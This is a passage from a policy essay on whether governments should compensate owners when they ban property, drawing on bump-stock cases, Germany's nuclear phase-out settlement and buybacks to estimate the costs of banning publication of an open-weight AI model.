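Maryland had passed its own ban on bump stocks and similar devices in April 2018. Owners could keep theirs if the ATF authorised it, but the ATF said it had no power to do so. In *Maryland Shall Issue v. Hogan* (2020), the Fourth Circuit rejected the owners' takings claim by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that Maryland had not physically taken the devices, because owners didn't have to hand them to the state or to anyone else. It said that the law might make the devices worthless, but that owners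 of heavily regulated goods should expect that risk.

Judge Julius Richardson dissented. Maryland's owners could no longer keep, use, sell or give away their devices, and he thought a government takes property when it forces the owner out of possession, whoever ends up with it. He cited an 1871 case in which the Supreme Court treated a dam's flooding of a man's land as a taking, although nobody had acquired the land. This seems the better view of the owner's loss, because an owner who has to destroy a device loses at least as much as one who has to hand it to the police.

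The Supreme Court declined to hear the Maryland case, but in June 2024 it struck down the federal rule in *Garland v. Cargill*. The majority reasoned that a rifle with a bump stock still fires only one shot for each "function of the trigger" (Vadum 2024), so the ATF had banned something that Congress had not. The decision also invalidated the assumption on which *McCutchen* rested.

RW Arms and its co-plaintiffs got their case reopened that September. The Court of Federal Claims (2025) let the takings claim go ahead in May 2025 but dismissed an alternative claim for illegal exaction, meaning that the government obtained money or property in breach of the law. Inverse Condemnation (2026), a property-law blog, reported a ruling in June 2026 that an order to destroy bump stocks could be a physical taking.

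Someone bringing a takings claim normally concedes that the government acted lawfully, which is hard to do after *Cargill*. However, in August 2024 the same appeals court let landlords bring a takings claim over a federal ban on evictions during the pandemic. The Supreme Court had found that ban unlawful, but the appeals court allowed the claim because the officials had acted within their normal duties.

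*Cargill* left people who obeyed the bump stock rule worse off than people who ignored it. Someone who hid a bump stock in 2019 may now own it legally, while someone who complied lost theirs without payment. Paying owners at the time would have narrowed that gap and left the government less exposed when its reading of the law turned out to be wrong.

### From a Kansas brewery to Lucas

The police-power argument goes back to *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887). Peter Mugler had built a brewery when brewing was legal, and it lost about three-quarters of its value when Kansas banned alcohol. The Supreme Court held that banning a use of property that the legislature validly finds harmful to health, morals or safety "cannot, in any just sense, be deemed a taking". On this view, owners hold property on the condition that they don't use it to injure the community, so enforcing that condition takes nothing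 that belonged to them. Maryland relied on the same idea in its *Brief in Opposition* (2021), which contrasts the police power with eminent domain, the power to acquire property for the public and pay for it.

Courts later applied the argument to owners who were hardly to blame. In *Hadacheck v. Sebastian* (1915), Los Angeles closed a brickyard on land that was outside the city when the owner bought it. He said the land's value fell from about $800,000 to $60,000. He received no compensation. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), Virginia made landowners cut down red cedars because they carried a fungus that damaged nearby apple orchards. The state covered only the cost of felling the trees.

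These cases depend on a distinction between preventing a harm and taking a benefit. An army that requisitions rifles for its soldiers gains the rifles and must pay for them, while police who melt down the same rifles gain only public safety. The cedar case fits both descriptions, because Virginia protected orchards from a disease but also sacrificed one group's trees to enrich another group. In *Lucas* (1992), Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the distinction is often "in the eye of the beholder". His rule about land that loses all its value has an exception for uses that older principles of property or nuisance law already forbade. The part of his opinion that helped Maryland was his warning to owners of goods.

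Australia's constitution requires payment for an *acquisition* of property. In 2012 tobacco companies claimed compensation for a law that made them sell cigarettes in plain packets. They had lost most of the use of their trademarks, but the High Court ruled against them because nobody had acquired anything. The acquisition test is somewhat clearer than the American one and easier to apply, but it ignores the size of the owner's loss.

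### When the owner was never dangerous

The principle that nobody should be paid to stop a public danger is a convincing reason not to pay for a leaking chemical tank or a batch of poisoned food, where the owner's property is itself the threat. But most banned guns and bump stocks never hurt anyone. If 400,000 Americans each owned a bump stock and ten of them were planning a massacre, which is probably far too high a guess, one owner in 40,000 would be dangerous. A ban would make the other 399,990 give up a harmless possession because officials couldn't identify the ten.

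One man's attack in Las Vegas showed a danger that may well justify the ban, but as with quarantine, that doesn't settle who should bear the cost. If it did, a legislature could confiscate any model of car, kitchen knife or computer that a murderer had once used, without paying the owners. Maryland Shall Issue's *Court Uphold's MD's Taking of Rapid Fire Trigger Activators*, a statement by the group that lost the case, complains that the ruling lets a state ban possession of any personal property as long as the state doesn't keep it. Inverse Condemnation accepts that a ban might be a public good but asks why one owner should pay for the public's change of mind.

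Owners have a stronger case for compensation if the object was lawful when they bought it, and a stronger one still if officials had told them it was. Western Standard's *Liberals begin national gun grab program for individuals, Quebec first to participate* (2026) quotes Quebec's public security minister making this point about Canada's gun owners: "People bought firearms that they believed were allowed." Mugler could say the same of his brewery, but the brewery, unlike an unused rifle, was producing what the state considered harmful.

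The risk of overinvestment is a better reason not to pay than the claim that the owners were dangerous. In 1984 the economists Lawrence Blume, Daniel Rubinfeld and Perry Shapiro showed that people who expect full compensation tend to invest too much in property that the government may later need. Dealers in dangerous goods have a similar incentive. RW Arms reportedly took over the stock of a leading bump-stock manufacturer in 2018, after the government had proposed the ban. Paying full price for that stock would protect the company from a risk it chose to take. But this objection applies only to late purchases, not to someone who bought a single bump stock in 2012, so a government could deal with it by paying only for what people acquired before it announced its plans.

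### Payment as a debt and payment for compliance

A government might pay gun owners because it owes them for property they owned lawfully, or because it wants guns that the police can't find. These reasons call for different schemes. If the money is a debt, people who immediately destroyed their guns have the same claim as people who waited for an offer, and the government still owes them when the budget runs out. If the money is meant to get people to comply, the government only needs to offer enough that they hand in their guns. It can set a deadline, and it may even pay people who had no right to own a gun.

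Canada's scheme only partly treats compensation as a debt. Public Safety Canada's *Government of Canada opens the Assault-Style Firearms Compensation Program* (2026) promises "fair compensation" to law-abiding owners, which implies that the government owes them the money. Yet the government processed claims mainly in order of arrival, subject to available funds, and owners who missed the deadline still have to obey the ban. New Zealand's scheme comes closer to paying a debt because its price list was based on each gun's value, not on how hard the gun would have been to find.

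Whether payment persuades an owner to surrender a gun depends on what he expects to gain by keeping it. In an invented example, a rifle is worth $2,000 to its owner. He thinks there is a 2% chance that the police will find it, and being caught would be as bad for him as losing $50,000. His expected penalty is $1,000, so keeping the rifle is worth $1,000 to him. He will keep it if the government offers nothing but give it up for $1,200, so the government does not need to offer the full compensation of $2,000.

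It is hard to tell from the actual schemes how much the money achieved. New Zealand doesn't know how many guns it missed, and Canadians who didn't declare their guns may have been defying the ban or waiting for the Supreme Court to rule. American owners reportedly surrendered fewer than a thousand bump stocks to the ATF in the months after the rule appeared, but they could also comply by destroying the devices at home, which left no official record. The low count therefore doesn't establish mass disobedience.

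### Weights that people have already downloaded

A buyback works because a person who sells a rifle no longer has it, whereas someone who surrenders a disk of model weights may have kept another copy. If a hidden copy is worth as much to its holder as the rifle in the example, and the risks are the same, payment changes whether the owner keeps the rifle but not whether the holder keeps the weights.

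| Choice | Without payment | With $1,200 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Surrender the rifle | $0 | $1,200 |
| Keep the rifle | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Delete every copy of the weights | $0 | $1,200 |
| Surrender one copy and hide another | $1,000 | $2,200 |

The $1,200 makes surrendering the rifle the better choice. A holder of model weights, however, can collect the $1,200 and still hide a copy, so hiding one remains $1,000 better for him. The government could change this by inspecting people who claim the money. If a claim more than doubled the chance of being caught, to above 4%, the expected penalty would exceed $2,000 and the holder would do better by keeping no copy. But the police would have to search private computers for a file that fits on an ordinary disk. Inspections are more practical at a company, where the model runs on known servers and an employee might report a hidden copy.

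Copying also invites false claims. In 2022 a man said he had collected $21,000 in gift cards at a gun buyback in New York State for parts he had made on a 3D printer. Model weights are much easier to copy than gun parts, so anyone could download a free model after the announcement and ask to be paid for deleting it. A payment scheme would need proof that each claimant had used the model before a cut-off date.

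Compensation makes more sense as a debt than as payment for compliance, but under a price list like New Zealand's, most claims would be worth nothing because the weights were free. People would mainly lose what they built on the weights. If a company spent $80,000 adapting a model to its work and could reuse its data to adapt a permitted model for $50,000, a payment of $50,000 would roughly cover its loss, apart from the disruption. A hobbyist who switches to another free model loses an evening or two. Neither endangered anyone, so public danger is as weak an argument against paying them as it is against paying the owner of an unused rifle.

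American courts might disagree. An order to delete weights doesn't require anyone to hand anything over, so the reasoning in the Maryland case would defeat a claim for a physical taking. Australia's test would probably give the same result, because the government would acquire nothing. Richardson's dissent helps the holders more, since a person who must delete every copy of a file can no longer use, share or sell it. But he was discussing devices that people owned outright, whereas someone who downloads a model usually gets a licence, sometimes with conditions that let the developer end it.

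The reasoning in *McCutchen* would matter most for future models. The appeals court refused compensation because a specific prohibition already existed when the owners bought their devices, and it distinguished this from a law that only gives an agency a broad goal. If Congress banned possession of open models that met a precise technical definition, people who downloaded such a model afterwards would have a weak claim to compensation, even if officials were slow to recognise that the definition covered it. A vague power to act against "dangerous" models would protect the government much less against such claims.

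Deletion orders are also harder to justify than gun bans. Criminals could no longer steal or buy the 640,000 guns that Australia melted down, but after an honest company deletes its copy of a model, the copies held by criminals or on servers abroad work as well as before. The order might still stop commercial services from offering the model cheaply to people without powerful computers. A government with only that aim could forbid such hosting, let private users keep their files, and compensate a few hosting companies instead of millions of people who had downloaded the model.

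## Germany's payment to nuclear operators

In 2011, after the Fukushima disaster, Germany set closing dates for all its nuclear power plants. Ten years later it agreed to pay four energy companies about €2.4 billion, which left most of their losses uncompensated. They still did better than American bump-stock owners, who had bought their devices lawfully and got nothing when the government banned them. The danger from nuclear plants resembled the one people fear from open models, because a catastrophe was very unlikely in any one year but could be enormous.

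### From a slow exit to a fast one

In 2001 the German government and the energy companies agreed to phase out nuclear power. Each plant could generate a fixed amount of electricity and then had to close, and a 2002 act made this law. The allowances were based on an operating life of 32 years, long enough for the owners to recover their investment and make a reasonable profit. They totalled 2,623 terawatt-hours (TWh), or about 262 years of output from one reactor. A company could transfer an allowance from an old plant to a newer one, and the act set no final date for closing the plants.

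The coalition that took office in 2009 wanted to keep the plants running longer. On 28 October 2010 parliament voted to let them generate a further 1,804 TWh, which extended the plants' lives by about 12 years on average. According to *Die Schlussrechnung*, a comment in the German economics journal *Wirtschaftsdienst*, a contract split the expected proceeds from the extension equally between the companies and the federal government.

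On 11 March 2011 a tsunami led to three meltdowns at the Fukushima plant in Japan. Five days later Germany's environment ministry announced a moratorium on nuclear energy. That summer parliament cancelled the whole extension and set fixed closing dates, the first in August 2011 and the last at the end of 2022. E.ON, RWE and Swedish state-owned Vattenfall challenged the new law in Germany's highest court, but they did not challenge the 2002 exit.

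### Why the ban was lawful

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* (2016) upheld most of the law. The German constitution requires compensation for expropriation, but the court held that the state expropriates property only when it acquires the property for itself or someone else. Nobody had acquired the reactors or the right to run them, so parliament had only limited how the owners could use them.

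Australia's High Court had ended its analysis at about this point when it rejected the tobacco companies' claim. The German court also asked whether the limit was proportionate, which depended on the public benefit, the owners' trust in the existing law and how the law treated them compared with their competitors. If a justified limit burdens some owners too heavily, the state can make it lawful by paying them, though the court preferred exemptions and transition periods. It also held that an owner facing an unjustified restriction must ask a court to remove it, and can't accept it and demand payment instead.

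The companies argued that parliament had contradicted itself by extending the plants' lives and then reversing course within a year, although nobody had learned anything new about the safety of German reactors. The court replied that whether to tolerate a high-risk technology is a political decision that depends heavily on public acceptance, especially when an accident is extremely unlikely but could do extreme damage. Parliament could therefore respond to public fear after Fukushima without new technical findings. But the court added that a serious restriction must rest on realistically recognisable dangers, and that a change in public attitudes will often not justify a sudden reversal that ruins protected investments.

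By this reasoning, a government could ban open release after an AI disaster abroad without showing that models had become more dangerous since it last considered the question. It would still need to point to a real danger, so evidence that a ban barely reduces the risk would count against the ban.

### A gift and a promise

The court let parliament cancel the 1,804 TWh of allowances without paying for them. The companies had done nothing to earn these allowances, which parliament had granted for reasons of energy policy, and had only a few months to adapt their business to them.

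The 2002 allowances were better protected because they were a form of compensation. Before 2002 the companies could run their plants indefinitely, and the state gave them the allowances to make up for ending that right. RWE also had an allowance of 99 TWh for Mülheim-Kärlich, a plant that had already closed. It received this allowance in a settlement, in return for dropping a claim against the state of Rhineland-Palatinate and withdrawing its application for an operating licence. The court held that once a legislature has passed a transitional rule to protect people's expectations, it can't cut the rule short merely because its view of the risk has changed. It must show that keeping the rule would seriously harm the public.

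The fixed shutdown dates would leave Vattenfall unable to use about 46 TWh, or 30%, of its original allowance. RWE would lose between 36 and 42 TWh, or 5–6% of its allowance. Their competitors E.ON and EnBW could use their full allowances and would have capacity to spare. The court found no good reason for this difference. Parliament had closed the Krümmel plant, which Vattenfall half owned, after about 27 years, while the other plants were allowed to run for roughly the promised 32.

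RWE and Vattenfall could offer their unused allowances to E.ON and EnBW, but the court thought these two buyers could largely dictate the price. It also found that letting RWE and Vattenfall generate the missing electricity would have added only about eight and a half reactor-years to the 262 in the original plan, so Parliament had imposed a large loss on the two companies for little extra safety.

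### Money spent in reliance on the extension

The court also required compensation for investments that the companies made because of the 2010 extension and that became worthless when it was reversed. This is a reliance loss, meaning money spent in justified trust that the rules would not change. RWE, for example, argued that without the extension it would have closed its Biblis A reactor in mid-2011 instead of investing further in upgrading it.

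Only investments made between 28 October 2010, when parliament voted for the extension, and 16 March 2011, when the ministry announced the moratorium, could qualify for compensation. The governing parties had promised an extension a year before the vote, but the court held that until parliament acts, "investors act at their own risk". The state did not have to compensate the companies for the profits they had hoped to make from the extension, but it could not encourage them to invest and then leave them with the whole loss.

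The court applied similar reasoning to wind power four years later. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Constitutional complaints against the Offshore Wind Energy Act partially successful* (2020) announced that a law changing the rules for offshore wind farms was unconstitutional because it did not compensate developers for planning and site surveys on projects begun under the old law.

### How the settlement priced the losses

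Parliament passed a compensation law in 2018. World Nuclear News' *Germany agrees compensation for nuclear phaseout* reports that it provided for up to €1 billion, but the companies would have learned the exact amount only in 2023. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 29 September 2020* found that this law had never taken effect. The law needed either the European Commission's approval or a binding statement that approval was unnecessary, but the government had relied on an expressly non-binding letter. The court also found that the law would not have remedied the original violation, partly because its limits on payment could have left Vattenfall with too little.

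The government then negotiated. It signed a contract with the companies in March 2021, and parliament passed the necessary law in June. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Achtzehnten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Atomgesetzes* (2021), the federal government's bill, lists these payments in millions of euros:

| Company | Unusable 2002 allowances | Investments in reliance on the extension | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
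| Vattenfall | 1,425.4 | – | 1,425.4 |
| RWE | 860.4 | 20.0 | 880.4 |
| EnBW | – | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| E.ON | – | 42.5 | 42.5 |
| **Total** | **2,285.8** | **142.5** | **2,428.3** |

The Bundesregierung's 2021 contract, *Öffentlich-rechtlicher Vertrag über die Zahlung eines finanziellen Ausgleichs aufgrund des beschleunigten Atomausstiegs*, sets a price of €33.22 per megawatt-hour for unusable allowances, "derived from current market conditions". RWE's 25.9 million megawatt-hours came to €860.4 million. Vattenfall sold 13 million megawatt-hours of its allowance to E.ON's nuclear subsidiary, which refused to pay more than €13.92 per megawatt-hour, and the government paid the remaining €19.30. The low price of €13.92 supports the court's view that Vattenfall's competitors could dictate terms.

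The law did not require the figure of €33.22. According to the *Bericht zu TOP 14 fuer die 109. Sitzung des AfU* (2021), a report to parliament's environment committee, no court had ruled on the amount, the interest or the method of calculation, which the government and the companies disputed. The companies also dropped all their lawsuits over the phase-out, including an international arbitration in which Vattenfall was claiming about €4.7 billion. The settlement therefore partly reflects the value to both sides of avoiding more litigation, so it is only a rough measure of the loss.

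Irrek (2021) objected that Vattenfall apparently got paid whether or not its plants could have generated the electricity safely. Krümmel had been mostly out of service since 2007. The court had rejected a similar argument because the 2002 act set no deadline for using the allowance, so a company could repair a plant without losing it, and because nobody had shown a specific safety defect that would have stopped Krümmel from restarting. The court's reasoning justifies some payment, but a plant with a long record of shutdowns might never have used its full allowance.

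### What the companies didn't get

The court had said that payment for the unusable allowances did not have to match their full value. The industry association BDEW pointed out in its *Referentenentwurf für ein Achtzehntes Gesetz zur Änderung des Atomgesetzes* that the government's draft saved taxpayers money by not paying the allowances' 2011 value plus ten years' interest.

The cancelled extension was a much larger loss. Compensating the companies for its 1,804 TWh at €33.22 per megawatt-hour would have cost about €60 billion, or 25 times the whole settlement. This figure overstates their loss, because half the proceeds would have gone to the government and the rest would have arrived over many years. But it shows how much money depended on the court's decision to treat the extension as a political gift. The companies' only compensation for the cancellation was the €142.5 million for their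 investments.

The law also named only four companies. It gave nothing to their workers, to suppliers or to the towns around the plants.

### Reliance and equal burdens

The judgment rests on two principles. Under **protected reliance**, a state that leads people to invest and then changes the rules should bear at least part of their loss. Under **equal sharing of public burdens**, a measure for everyone's benefit should not cost a few people much more than others in the same position.

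French law has a well-known example of equal sharing of public burdens. In 1934 France banned cream substitutes to protect its dairy farmers, which forced the company La Fleurette to stop making a product from milk, peanut oil and egg yolks. France's highest administrative court awarded the company compensation in 1938, reasoning that the whole community should bear a burden created in the general interest. The product endangered nobody, so the case supports compensation for a nuclear operator or an AI developer less than it first seems to.

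The German court applied equal sharing more narrowly. It compared nuclear companies with one another and did not consider whether taxpayers should share the cost of the phase-out with the whole industry. A state can remedy unequal treatment between competitors without spending public money, and the court suggested letting the disadvantaged companies run their plants longer or giving them a right to transfer their allowances on reasonable terms. The government rejected longer operation, although it would have cost taxpayers less, because it wanted the plants closed as early as possible.

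### Should firms have seen it coming?

The main objection to compensating firms for investments they made in reliance on existing law is that it rewards them for ignoring regulation they could have foreseen. The economist and lawyer Louis Kaplow argued in 1986 that firms should generally bear the risk of legal change as they bear other business risks, because compensation makes them invest as if the law could never change.

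Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer could spend $50 million training a model for open release. It would earn $80 million from related services if release stayed legal and nothing if the government banned it. The developer thinks there is a 50% chance of a ban.

| | No ban | Ban | Average result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No compensation | $30 million gain | $50 million loss | $10 million loss |
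| Government refunds the spending | $30 million gain | $0 | $15 million gain |

Without compensation, the developer would sensibly drop the project. With a promised refund it goes ahead, and taxpayers lose $25 million on average.

The objection is strong when a firm can judge the risk at least as well as the government can, but weaker when the government controls the risk and has just told firms they may proceed. If a government never compensates firms for its reversals, they have less reason to trust its promises and may refuse to make investments it badly wants, such as safety upgrades.

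The German court dealt with part of the problem by denying compensation for investments made after the moratorium. But it considered what the law permitted rather than how likely the law was to change. Opposition parties had said in 2010 that they would reverse the extension if they returned to power, so a careful company would have seen some risk. The court said the companies did not have to expect parliament to abandon its own policy before the next election. That seems fair for an investment that pays off within two or three years, but less fair for one that needs the full 12 years.

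### A developer before and after the warnings

Suppose a government enacts a law allowing developers to publish any model that passes certain tests. A developer then spends $4 million a month on training. After five months, a disaster abroad leads the government to announce a ban, but the developer continues training for another three months. Under the German rule, only the first $20 million could count as reliance. If the developer can recover 70% of that by selling access to the model, its reliance loss is $6 million. It has no claim for the $12 million it spent after the announcement, or for the profits it expected from open release.

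Few AI developers have a law this clear to rely on. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open-weight models, but it is a policy document, closer to the German coalition's 2009 promise than to parliament's vote. A developer that trained a model simply because nothing forbade its release has an arguable claim for wasted costs, and a better one if it had already entered an official approval process. It can't expect much more, because the Federal Constitutional Court held that companies have no general right to keep favourable market conditions.

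A developer that trained its model after a warning has a weaker claim to compensation, but not every warning should count. Researchers have called for limits on open models for years, and if such calls were enough, nobody could rely on the law. The German court said that formally introducing a bill can weaken trust in the existing law, although it can't create trust in the new one. China's draft export controls of October 2026 are specific enough to give similar notice, since they set thresholds that a developer can check before training. As under the *Penn Central* test, a developer that trains a model after such notice has little ground for saying the ban upset its expectations.

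Even that developer could demand equal treatment. If the government banned its model but let a rival publish an equally dangerous one, the developer would be in a position like Vattenfall's, and the first remedy should be to apply the same rule to both. It would have a weaker complaint if companies with closed models could keep selling access, because the particular danger comes from publication.

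The court's preference for transition periods over money is hard to apply to open models. Germany could have let Krümmel run for a few more years and then closed it, at a small additional risk. But a government could not withdraw a model's weights once a developer had published them during a transition period, so it would have to offer money or supervised access instead.

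## Pricing a ban on one open model

The German settlement valued the nuclear operators' losses at €33.22 for each megawatt-hour they couldn't generate. An unpublished AI model has no such unit, because its developer would have given it away and nobody knows who would have used it. Economists have ways of valuing things without a price, and the example below applies them to a hypothetical ban.

American officials were not yet close to a general ban in November 2026. Two Republican committee chairmen urged a ban limited to Chinese models in federal systems and high-risk critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. The administration was considering a milder rule that would make companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

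### The imaginary ban

An American developer trains an open-weight model as capable as the best closed models, and the government forbids it to publish the weights. The example makes these assumptions:

- The ban lasts a year, and the government also refuses any other open model of equal ability during that time.
- Closed models of equal ability stay on sale, and the developer may sell access to its own model.
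- Everyone can keep using older open models, which are about four months behind.
- Without the ban, 4,500 American companies, 300 research groups and 50,000 people with powerful home computers would have run the model. Another 10 million Americans would have used it through apps.
- Only American losses count, and only those from the first year, except for the developer's.

The four-month gap comes from Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress. It found that since January 2026 the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, a gap similar to the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The user numbers are invented, as is every figure below without a named source.

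### The developer's lost profit

The developer's lost profit is what it would have earned by publishing the model, minus what it can earn under the ban. Much of the gain from publishing comes late. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) estimates from Hugging Face data that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its short-term cost to a developer.

Suppose publication would have cost the developer $40 million in lost sales of access in the first year. It would have brought in $18 million from hosting and support that year, and $37 million in later years from customers attracted by the developer's reputation. The ban therefore costs the developer $15 million overall, although it saves the developer $22 million in the first year. An official who looked only at the first year's accounts would find no loss, and the later $37 million is the kind of hoped-for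 income that American courts rejected in the secrecy cases.

If the developer had already spent $600,000 preparing the release, it could not add this to the $15 million, because it would have spent the money with or without the ban. It could claim the $600,000 instead of the $15 million, which would be easier to prove.

### What companies would pay for a substitute

Replacement cost is the extra amount someone has to pay for the nearest substitute. In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) found that closed models on OpenRouter cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens (words or parts of words) in mid-2025, while open models cost $0.23. At those prices, a company that processes 10 billion tokens a month would pay about $196,000 more a year for closed models.

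However, the average price gap can exaggerate the loss. On OpenRouter, open models handled about 21% of tokens but earned only 4% of revenue. If their users had paid the average closed price, total spending would have risen by about 21%. Nagle and Yue instead calculated what would happen if each user moved to the cheapest closed model that scored at least as well. Spending would have risen by only 1% to 3.5%, because closed developers also sell small, cheap models. Those may not be good enough to replace a frontier model, so the hypothetical ban would probably cost the banned model's users more than this. A congressional report cited in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) found that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones.

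A company can also avoid the higher price by keeping an older open model. If the older model's extra mistakes cost it $60,000 a year, it loses that amount instead of $196,000. Suppose 4,000 companies do this, and the other 500 switch to a closed model because they need the best one available. Those 500 lose about $220,000 each, including $24,000 for privacy and independence, explained below. The companies' total loss is then $350 million.

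That is a lot for one model, given that Nagle and Yue estimate that losing every open model would have cost users worldwide between $350 million and $1.23 billion in 2025. But use has grown quickly since then. Uren reports that open models received 60% of American requests on OpenRouter in August 2026. If the market and the open models' share of it have both tripled, losing all of them would now cost roughly $3 billion to $11 billion a year. The barred model would need to account for between 3% and 11% of open-model use to be worth $350 million, which is plausible for a leading model.

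OpenRouter's data could overstate or understate the use of open models. Its customers are unusually willing to use them, as Nagle told MIT Sloan, but the data don't cover companies that run models on their own machines. The estimate also leaves out the value of adapting a model. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its own model on top of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. A company that had planned to do the same with the banned model could lose far more than $220,000.

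Nagle and Yue's best-known result is that users could have saved $24.8 billion in 2025 by moving from closed models to open ones that were cheaper and scored higher. Those users had not moved, perhaps because they trusted their suppliers or found switching expensive. A ban would take away their chance to save that money later, so counting the full $24.8 billion as their loss would overstate it.

The other figure concerns ordinary open-source software. Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou estimated in 2024 that rewriting the most widely used open-source code would cost about $4 billion if it were done once, but $8.8 trillion if every company that used the code had to write its own. The second estimate is about 2,000 times the first because companies in that scenario can't share a replacement. But companies that lose access to one AI model can share a replacement by buying access to another.

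### What users would pay, and what they would accept

Ordinary users have no invoices to compare, so economists ask them about their choices. Suppose a hobbyist would pay at most $60 a year for the model (his willingness to pay) but, if he already had it, would not give it up for less than $150 (his willingness to accept).

In standard economic theory, these amounts should be close for a cheap product with good substitutes. They can diverge because income limits what a person can pay but not what he can demand. If nothing can replace the thing he loses, even a large sum may not make up for it. People also tend to dislike losing something more than they like gaining it. In a 1990 experiment, Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler gave some students a coffee mug. The owners typically wanted about $7 to sell it, while buyers would pay only about $3. John Horowitz and Kenneth McConnell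 reviewed 45 such studies in 2002 and found that willingness to accept was about seven times willingness to pay on average, and about three times for ordinary goods.

The mug experiment also included students who had no mug and could choose between receiving one and receiving money. They valued it at about $3, like the buyers. People waiting for an unpublished model are in the same position as these students, which suggests using the lower figure. But someone who thinks the public had a right to the model would see the ban as taking something from the public, and would use the higher figure. The choice of method therefore depends partly on whether anyone was entitled to the release.

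*What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) is the best survey of willingness to accept for AI tools. In March 2026, the researchers asked 1,908 American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for an amount chosen at random from seven between $1 and $500. They used the answers to estimate how many people would refuse at each price. Half would have given up the tools for about $11. The average was much higher, at $124.50, because some people valued the tools very highly, and 12% refused even $500. The method follows an earlier study of digital goods, *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being* (Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Collis, 2018).

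These figures are far too high for the loss of one model, because people who lose it keep all the others. The values that users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude placed on their tools did not differ significantly, which suggests that most people could switch without losing much. The offers were also hypothetical, so nobody had to go without AI for a month.

The average rose from $98 in July 2025 to $124.50 eight months later. If better models caused the whole increase, four months of progress were worth about $13 a month, or $160 a year. That is a rough ceiling, because habit probably caused part of the increase. The example uses $160 a year for each of the 50,000 people who would have run the model at home and refuse to use a hosted one. It assumes a loss of $5 a year for each of the 10 million app users, who would hardly notice which model an app runs on.

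### Privacy, independence and research

Some kinds of privacy have a market price. A company can pay a provider to run a model on separate servers, at an assumed extra cost of $15,000 a year in this example. Many companies already get privacy this way. Airbnb told Reuters that it runs Chinese open models only through approved American providers, which keep its data separate.

Personal privacy is harder to price because people's answers depend heavily on what they start with. In a 2013 study, Alessandro Acquisti, Leslie John and George Loewenstein gave shoppers either a $10 gift card that kept their purchases anonymous or a $12 card that recorded purchases under their names, then let them swap. About half of those who started with the anonymous card kept it, but only about a tenth of those who started with the $12 card gave up $2 for anonymity. A hobbyist who already runs models at home would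 probably ask for much more compensation than one who has always used a hosted service.

Independence from a supplier can be priced like insurance. The industry letter of July 2026, reprinted in IT-Online's *Tech leaders clash over open source AI* (2026), argues that open weights protect customers from being locked into one provider. Suppose a company faces a 10% chance each year that its closed model will be unavailable for 18 days, as Anthropic's Fable 5 was in June 2026, and that each day would cost it $5,000. Its expected loss is $9,000 a year. Adding the $15,000 for separate servers gives the $24,000 mentioned above.

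The newspaper Dawn reports that the combined OpenRouter share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI fell from 55% to 33% between January and June 2026. Lower prices probably explain more of the fall than companies' desire for independence does, because the government's order came only near the end of that period.

Research on a model's internals, such as how it represents a lie, has no market price. One way to estimate the loss is to add up what each group would spend to get similar results another way, such as by repeating its experiments on an older model. At $100,000 a group, the 300 groups would lose $30 million. This estimate leaves out the largest loss, because most of the benefit of a discovery about AI safety goes to the public, and paying the researchers would not give the public the discovery.

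### How the sum changes with a delay

The groups' losses total $453 million for the year-long ban. The table compares this with two cases in which the losses are shorter. In the second column, the government bars only this model and lets a rival publish an equally capable one four months later. In the third, it lets the developer publish after four months, but the developer still loses $12 million because the model no longer leads by then. The other losses are assumed to build up evenly over the year.

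| Loss in millions of dollars | Year-long ban on all equal models | Ban on one model, equal rival after four months | Four-month delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | 15 | 15 | 12 |
| Companies | 350 | 117 | 117 |
| Research groups | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Home and app users | 58 | 19 | 19 |
| **Total** | **453** | **161** | **158** |

Some of these losses could overlap. If companies passed $20 million of their extra costs on to app users, that sum should move from the companies' row to the users' row, because counting it in both would inflate the total.

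If others soon publish an equal model, a ban on a single model costs everyone except the developer no more than a short delay, and it protects the public for only four months. The wait may be longer. *how far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that open models are almost twice as far behind as public benchmarks indicate. If an equal model took eight months to appear, the total in the second column would be about $307 million. Security researchers might wait longer than others, since Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months in October 2026.

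The AI researcher Sam Marks proposed a delay with no fixed end in *Thoughts on open source AI* (2023). He borrows the idea from computer security, where someone who discovers a flaw usually tells the affected parties, gives them time to fix it, and then publishes the details. Google, for example, allowed 90 days after it broke a widely used security function called SHA-1. Marks would apply similar steps to an open model:

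1. Evaluators look for serious new harms that the model makes possible. They may retrain it and combine it with other tools, as criminals could.
2. They disclose what they find, perhaps to the government.
3. The developer and others protect society against those harms, for example by distributing software that detects AI-written phishing messages or by making DNA suppliers screen their orders.
4. The developer may publish once some authority certifies that the protection works.

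A harmless model would pass at once, while one that enabled an unstoppable attack would never pass. Marks likes that this rule suits both sides, because it permits release if supporters of open models are right about the danger and prevents it if their critics are right. But he endorses the proposal only about halfway, mainly because evaluators might miss something. A model that is safe today could also become dangerous a few months later if someone combines it with a better closed model.

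Unlike Google, the developer can't set a deadline. Marks concedes that the companies and officials responsible for the protection could "drag their feet forever", and suggests fining companies that do. One reader replied that nobody has a reason to certify a model, so the rule would in practice ban open release for all but the largest developers.

Compensation could supply part of the missing pressure to finish the DNA screening rules. In the example, companies and research groups lose about $32 million a month. A government that owed them this sum for every month of delay would have a good reason to finish the rules quickly, but also a reason to certify the model too early. Someone other than the office that pays should therefore decide whether the model is safe.

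### Could the winners pay the losers?

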